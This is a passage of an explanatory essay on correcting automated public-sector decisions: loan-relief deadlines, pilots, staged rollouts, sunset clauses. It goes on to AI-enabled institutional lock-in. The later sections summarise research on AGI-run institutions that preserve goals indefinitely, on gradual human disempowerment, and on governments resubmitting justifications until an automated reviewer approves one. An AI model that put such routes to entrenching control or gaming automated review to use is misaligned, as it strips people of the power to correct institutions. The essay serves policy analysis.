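Federal law lets students have their loans cancelled if their college deceived them. When borrowers sued in June 2019, more than 210,000 applications were waiting for a decision. The 2022 settlement provided automatic cancellation for about 196,000 people from 151 listed colleges and a simplified review for roughly 100,000 others. It also covered the more than 250,000 people who applied in the months before a judge gave it final approval that November. The Education Department had to decide these later applications by 28 January 2026, and anyone still waiting on that date would get full relief.

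IBTimes UK's *450K Borrowers Win Debt Relief After Years of Limbo* reports that the department had made only about 60,000 of these decisions by the deadline. The department asked for another 18 months, arguing that cancelling loans on unexamined claims was unfair to taxpayers. The courts refused, and on 17 July 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the department's last attempt, noting that it had accepted these obligations voluntarily. The borrowers' lawyers value the whole settlement at more than $23 billion.

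The department's objection is serious. Some of the people who get relief were probably not deceived, and nobody will now find out how many. But when an agency does not decide, someone has to bear the cost, and before the settlement the borrowers bore all of it. One woman's balance grew from about $250,000 to about $400,000 while her claim was open.

The deadline protected applicants but did much less to speed up the agency, which left most of the applications undecided even though it knew the consequence. Fines for late decisions in the Dutch redress operation also failed to make officials work faster, but a Dutch parent who is paid a fine still has to wait for a decision, whereas an American borrower gets the relief they applied for once the deadline passes. A welfare agency could adopt a similar rule for computed debts, so that a disputed debt lapses unless an official verifies it within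 six months.

| | Austria | Carer's Allowance | *Sweet* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The AMS, for every affected person | The DWP, which contacts carers only if it needs more information | The Education Department, for people who had applied by November 2022 |
| Who bears further delay | Recipients, though the government plans to stop their claims from expiring | Carers, since the DWP's announcement sets no completion date | The government, once it missed the decision deadline, although borrowers still wait for the cancellation itself |
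| What stays uncorrected | Underpayments more than about three years old | Debts that had another cause | Private loans, and later applications, which join the ordinary queue |

All three reversals needed outside pressure. One claimant spent more than four years on the Austrian case, Carers UK says it campaigned for over seven years, and the American borrowers won their appeals ruling seven years after they sued. Once the agencies had to act, they could do so without new applications in each country, as the British Parliament could when it quashed the Horizon convictions. This makes it harder for an agency to argue that it can only correct the cases of people who come forward.

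### What a pilot is worth

It is cheaper to keep a choice reversible from the start. Suppose an agency is considering a new system that has a 70% chance of working, which would be worth 100, and a 30% chance of failing, which would cost 150. The units could be millions of euros, with harm to citizens included. If the agency commits now and can't turn back, the expected value is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25.

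This is positive, so committing looks better than doing nothing. But suppose that a pilot costing 10 would reveal whether the system works. The agency would then adopt it only in the good case, and the expected value would be

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 10 = 60.

The pilot avoids an expected loss of 45, so waiting is no longer worthwhile once the losses it causes exceed 45, including the benefits people miss while they wait for a system that would have worked. The gain from waiting, which economists call option value, comes entirely from what the agency learns, not from the delay itself.

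Real pilots can be wrong. If this one is right 80% of the time, whether the system is good or bad, there is a 0.56 probability that the system is good and the agency adopts it, and a 0.06 probability that it is bad and the agency adopts it. The expected value is 56 − 9 − 10 = 37, still above 25, but the most the agency should pay for the pilot falls from 45 to 22.

The agency may not need to wait if it can reverse its decision with little loss. If it could adopt the system at once, discover a failure quickly and undo everything for a total loss of 30, the expected value would be 70 − 9 = 61, slightly better than with the perfect pilot. This works only if the 30 covers all the damage, which it would not for a system that can lead to evictions.

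The same numbers help explain why agencies skip pilots that would be good for society. Suppose the agency would bear only 30 of the loss of 150, and claimants would bear the rest. Counting only its own budget, the agency would gain 61 by committing immediately and 60 by running the pilot. It would therefore commit, because its otherwise correct calculation leaves out the claimants' losses.

### Staged rollout and a manual route

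A staged rollout lets an agency test a new rule on a small group first, which limits the damage if the rule is faulty. If the rule gets 2% of cases wrong, a first stage of 5,000 people produces 100 wrong decisions, while an immediate launch to a million people produces 20,000. Choosing the first 5,000 people at random would also let the agency compare them with people whose cases went through the old process.

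The first stage of a rollout has to last long enough for harm to appear later in the chain. A three-month trial of a program that calculates debts might show low costs and few complaints because wages and tax refunds are seized later. An agency that measures only the results of its own decisions may conclude that the trial succeeded. Ideally, it would follow the first group of people through other agencies' decisions before expanding the program.

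Which public tasks to automate first depends partly on whether the effects of an error can be reversed. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a policy paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, sorts tasks by how much they vary and how vulnerable people's rights are to an error. Tasks are less vulnerable if an error would not interfere with human rights or if the interference can be reversed. On this scheme, a routine appointment reminder would be a reasonable first task, but a decision to stop someone's only income would not.

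An agency also needs people who can do the work without the software if it is to turn back after a launch. Suppose it decides 100,000 cases a month and sends a random 2,000 of them to experienced staff, who do not see the software's answer. Those staff keep their skills, and the agency can keep comparing their decisions with the software's. But they handle only 2% of the workload, so if the agency had to switch the software off, it would have to decide the most urgent cases first, continue existing payments provisionally for everyone else, and use the experienced staff to train others. Keeping this manual route costs money even when the software works well, which makes it an obvious target for savings, and an agency that wants to keep it may need to protect it in law.

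### Do sunset clauses work?

A sunset clause makes a law or an authorisation expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott recommends such clauses for public-sector AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights. With a sunset clause, a system's supporters must assemble a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents having to assemble one to end it. The supporters can also be asked for evidence when they seek renewal.

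Expiry dates have a mixed record in other areas of law. British income tax is formally temporary, and Parliament has kept renewing it since 1842. In the United States, Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states soon had one. Richard Kearney's survey of the states published in 1990 found that roughly a third had since repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews these laws required took legislators a lot of time and seldom closed an important agency.

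Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent a few months later. One of the other two allowed the government to demand business records, and officials used it to collect telephone records in bulk. When it came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. In 2020 the two chambers could not agree on another renewal, and the power lapsed. The expiry dates forced these votes, but in 2015 Congress was also under pressure from a leak that had exposed the bulk collection in 2013 and an appeals court ruling against it weeks before the vote.

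These histories suggest that an expiry date helps most when new evidence is available and critics are organised by the time it arrives, and that otherwise legislators tend to renew. None of them concerns an automated system, so they cannot show how often a sunset clause would have ended a faulty one. Legislators may be especially likely to renew an embedded system. If other agencies depend on its output and nobody can do the work by hand, letting it expire would leave benefits unpaid, so legislators will renew it. The clause therefore needs to provide for a review some time before the expiry date and a manual process that can take over.

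A sunset clause can also end a good programme, including one that protects people, if nobody renews it. It stops only future use of a system. If a system's authorisation lapses on 31 December, the debts it calculated on 30 December remain valid unless the law also requires the agency to review them.

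## Whether institutional lock-in could last for generations

Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings in less than two years, while Britain took about 25 years from the introduction of Horizon to clear most of the people convicted because of it. Judges, journalists, lawmakers and the victims forced these changes. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could allow an institution to withstand such pressure for centuries or much longer.

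The most detailed version of the argument is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They use "lock-in" for more than decisions that survive proof of error. A feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run future, previously uncertain, becomes much less so. This could describe a dictatorship, but also a guarantee of free elections that nobody wants to end. In global value lock-in, everyone with power holds values from a narrow range and is very unlikely to adopt others.

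### Goals that outlive their makers

Finnveden and colleagues assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They write that governments have changed or fallen because foreigners intervened, leaders aged and died, new technologies favoured new values, or insiders rebelled. An institution run by AGI might avoid all four. Most of the argument's premises go well beyond what existing systems can do.

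| Premise | What exists now | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| The institution can preserve its goals exactly | Reliable digital storage and saved copies of AI models | A stored mind that can apply the goals to situations nobody foresaw |
| AI systems pursue those goals faithfully | Training methods that work imperfectly | A solution to the problem of controlling what an AI system aims at, known as alignment |
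| The goals do not drift as the systems learn | The ability to reset software to an earlier version | Reliable tests of whether a changed system still has the original goals |
| AI can do all the work, including enforcement | Automation of some tasks | Administration, policing and defence without human staff |
| No rival can overthrow the institution | Competing states | A world government or a similarly dominant alliance |
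| Powerful people want such an institution | Leaders who seek lasting influence | Nothing technical |

Storing the goals is the easiest part. Suppose that each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year. If an institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance of a wrong result after a year is about 0.03%. With nine copies, it is about one in 80 million. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

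But an exact text still needs interpretation. For example, someone has to decide how an old right to privacy applies to devices its authors never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest also storing an AI system that has learned in detail what the founders wanted. The institution could restart this system from its original state whenever a hard case arose. It could also give several copies different summaries of the case and follow the majority. Voting would remove random drift, but it could miss a mistake that all the copies share because they began as the same system. If some idea kept confusing the copies, the institution could forbid anyone to investigate it.

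Such an institution might therefore be stable partly because it had stopped learning. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely. They consider the premises about storage and defence solid and those about alignment and drift less certain. They claim that such institutions would be feasible, but say much less about whether anyone is likely to build one.

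Evidence conflicts on how much death limits a regime. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If so, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing.

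### From ten years to ten thousand

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill makes the stronger claim that events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to shape civilisation for as long as it lasts. He adds that this could happen if rulers designed their successors, most of them AI, to share their values, so that the population would support the regime without coercion. It could also happen if countries signed treaties that AI systems on both sides enforce, or if defence became permanently easier than attack, so that borders stopped moving.

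A regime would not need all these tools at the start. If a world government could secure its power for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this strategy works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. The table compares three imaginary regimes that each have a 10% risk of falling in their first ten years.

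| Later risk | Chance of lasting 150 years | Chance of lasting 10,230 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every further decade | 21% | Practically zero |
| 10% in each further period, with each period twice as long as the last | 66% | 35% |
| The same periods, but the risk also halves each time | 82% | 81% |

The second regime is very durable but will almost certainly end eventually. Only the third has a good chance of lasting forever. MacAskill gives reasons why the risk of collapse might decline, such as better surveillance and forecasting, but does not estimate how fast. The second regime's durability would be enough for lock-in to last several generations.

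### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how lock-in could happen without anyone planning it. The paper argues that governments respond to people partly because people vote, but also because governments need them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers and police can refuse orders, and officials use judgment when they apply the law. If AI takes over this work, governments will have less reason to keep people satisfied.

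If wage earners provide 70% of a state's revenue and a tenth of them stop work, 7% of the revenue is at risk. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and wage earners provide only 10%, the same strike threatens 1%. Kulveit and colleagues compare the second kind of state with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. The comparison supports their argument only partly, because Norway became a major oil exporter and remained a democracy, although its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil.

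Kulveit and colleagues expect states to adopt AI anyway because it would cut costs and help them compete with other states. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar scenario for about 2049, in which legislatures still vote on budgets but AI systems make the decisions that matter.

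The state could make up for lost wages by sharing out the wealth that AI produces. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people depend on the state just as they lose influence over it. The decision chains that determine who gets paid would also matter more. A faulty income rule now affects people on a particular benefit, but it could affect most households if they lived on state payments.

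Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on incentives and historical comparisons. They do not measure how much influence people have already lost, but they suggest ways to do so, such as tracking AI's share of economic output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

### When people and an AI learn from each other

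Beliefs might become locked in even if no institution enforces them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people and one language model, all trying to estimate the same unknown number from noisy measurements. The language model learns from people's beliefs, and people learn from the language model. People treat its estimate as independent, although it already reflects their own beliefs, so they count their own evidence repeatedly. This differs from an information cascade, in which people set their own evidence aside.

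The model has two trust levels. The AI multiplies the weight of each person's belief by λ₁, and each person multiplies the weight of the AI's belief by λ₂. With N = 101 and both trust levels at 0.1, a piece of evidence from one person reaches the AI at a tenth of its original weight. It then reaches each of the 100 people at a hundredth. Added together, these have a weight of

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1,

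which is exactly what the evidence started with.

The critical value is 1. If the result is below 1, repeated evidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. At exactly 1, the estimates still approach the truth, but people become overconfident. Above 1, old evidence gains weight faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. The example's result is exactly 1, so the group just avoids lock-in, but if both trust levels rose to 0.11, the result would be 1.21 and the group would lock in.

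However, a "wrong" value in this model may be very close to the right one. If everyone starts without an opinion and the measurements err independently, the equations imply that the final error at trust levels of 0.11 would typically be about 2–3% of the error in a single measurement. Lock-in would do more harm if the early evidence were biased, because better evidence would arrive too late to correct the error. A chatbot with millions of users would not necessarily exceed the threshold, since Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

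Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people held opinions on four topics from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same language model summarising their opinions. On every topic, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people received no outside evidence, so the simulations could not test whether such evidence would change their minds.

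The data on real users are mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the test pointed towards less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

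Qiu and colleagues do not know why variety fell after the updates and call the evidence preliminary. People can also write about fewer subjects without adopting false beliefs. Lock-in would require beliefs that persist despite good evidence, and one year of conversations cannot show whether they would persist for generations.

### Officials who approve what AI has drafted

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues from Chinese history that rulers can lose power to whoever prepares their decisions. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380, which left him with more paperwork than one person could handle. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document. An emperor could reject the draft, but then he had to work out another answer himself, so he usually approved it. Niu expects officials to treat fluent AI drafts the same way.

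Ming secretaries drafted replies for roughly two centuries, until the dynasty fell in 1644. An arrangement like this can therefore outlast the people in it by generations, even without advanced technology. The comparison is less useful for predicting whether officials could take back control from an AI system, because an emperor could replace a secretary with another educated person.

In Niu's small statistical comparison of countries from 2016 to 2024, those with more capable and more digitalised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after accounting for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that these governments deal with failures internally, where the public cannot see them. But they may just have fewer failures, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Niu also uses the Dutch benefits scandal as an example of an algorithm preventing the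 state from seeing that people were innocent, although officials and judges made most of the decisions that ruined families.

Hila offers a model of why people might keep delegating as results get worse. If n people delegate to AI, each gets a payoff of

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort required and r is the benefit of using the same system as one more person. P falls as n rises because undetected errors spread. Suppose that P = 10 − 0.5n and that C and r both equal 1. As the number of users rises from one to ten, quality falls from 9.5 to 5, but each user's payoff rises from 10.5 to 15. Nobody has a reason to leave, even though everyone's results are worse.

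Lost skills could make such a choice last much longer. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a society in which people regain a skill in proportion to how much of it they still have. If they regained 10% of their remaining skill each year, they would need about seven years to recover from half the original level, but 48 years to recover from 1%. In the model, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI preserves much more skill. A real agency could often recover faster by recruiting experts or learning from written records, but the model gives another reason to keep some staff deciding cases by hand.

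### Procedures that a successor inherits

Review procedures can also outlast the government that created them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a formal model, without data, in which one government sets up AI-assisted administration and a later one may want to abuse it. The first government needs stable criteria and records to make AI decisions legally defensible. These make violations easier to detect, but officials also learn from them what will pass review.

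Suppose a new government wants a regulator to harass its opponents under lawful pretexts. If the government needs 50 officials to cooperate and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing the plan, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. An automated reviewer does not expose the plan, so the government can keep rewriting a rejected justification and resubmitting it. If each version independently has a 10% chance of passing review, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will pass, and the government can then reuse the version that worked.

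Peterson finds that once blatant violations are deterred, making review more standardised and easier to audit can increase the danger from insiders. A government may also expand its use of AI under temporary pressure and leave its successors with procedures that are hard to reverse. The danger from insiders complicates the case for provenance records and fixed software tests, because a hostile government could study them too. Peterson does not recommend abandoning such checks. An agency could limit repeated submissions and record every attempt, so that outside auditors can see when someone is searching for a version that passes.

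### Would anything stay locked in for that long?

History gives good reason to doubt that institutional lock-in could last for generations. Courts and elections overturn policies, crises discredit governments, and rivals replace them. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that immortality does not keep values stable. Cities, firms and nations can survive very long, but their values often change greatly. Software can be copied forever, but people keep changing it and it tends to deteriorate.

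MacAskill replies that past change does not guarantee future change, and compares history to a roulette ball that moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows that a changing system can become stable, but not that human history is such a system. His better argument is that specific causes of change, such as death and foreign conquest, might disappear. This argument depends on the earlier premises about political dominance and technologies that have not yet been developed, so it gives little reason to expect permanent lock-in from the systems agencies use now.

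Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection to the gradual route, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens disempowerment but omit feedback that would slow it. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise, strike or elect governments that restrict AI. They may do so long before AI can replace them, while they still have the power to succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their wealth to influence politics and states to use AI to prevent unrest. Neither side has evidence on which effect would be stronger. Jedlička does not rule out lock-in, but expects more conflict and reversals than a steady decline would involve.

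Competition and crises do not always undo a bad arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition between states gives them a reason to hand more control to AI, and in Peterson's model a crisis can lead to lasting automation.

Some lock-in is also desirable. A constitutional right protects people best if a temporary majority cannot remove it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except those people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill accepts that society may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to keep society open to debate and change could itself become permanent. His objection is serious because that body would need power over anyone who tried to end the debate. An ordinary bill of rights carries less of this risk if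 people can still amend it and the courts that enforce it depend on human judges and officials.

In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later made a much fuller argument, but it remains speculative because nobody can yet observe an institution run by AGI.

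Evidence about benefit systems is not enough to show that lock-in could last for generations. Dedyaev does not apply even his institutional ratchet to all welfare AI. Robodebt ended after less than five years, and the people who ended it could still sue, publish evidence and vote. Anyone forecasting lock-in over the next century must also assume that people will lose these means of stopping it.
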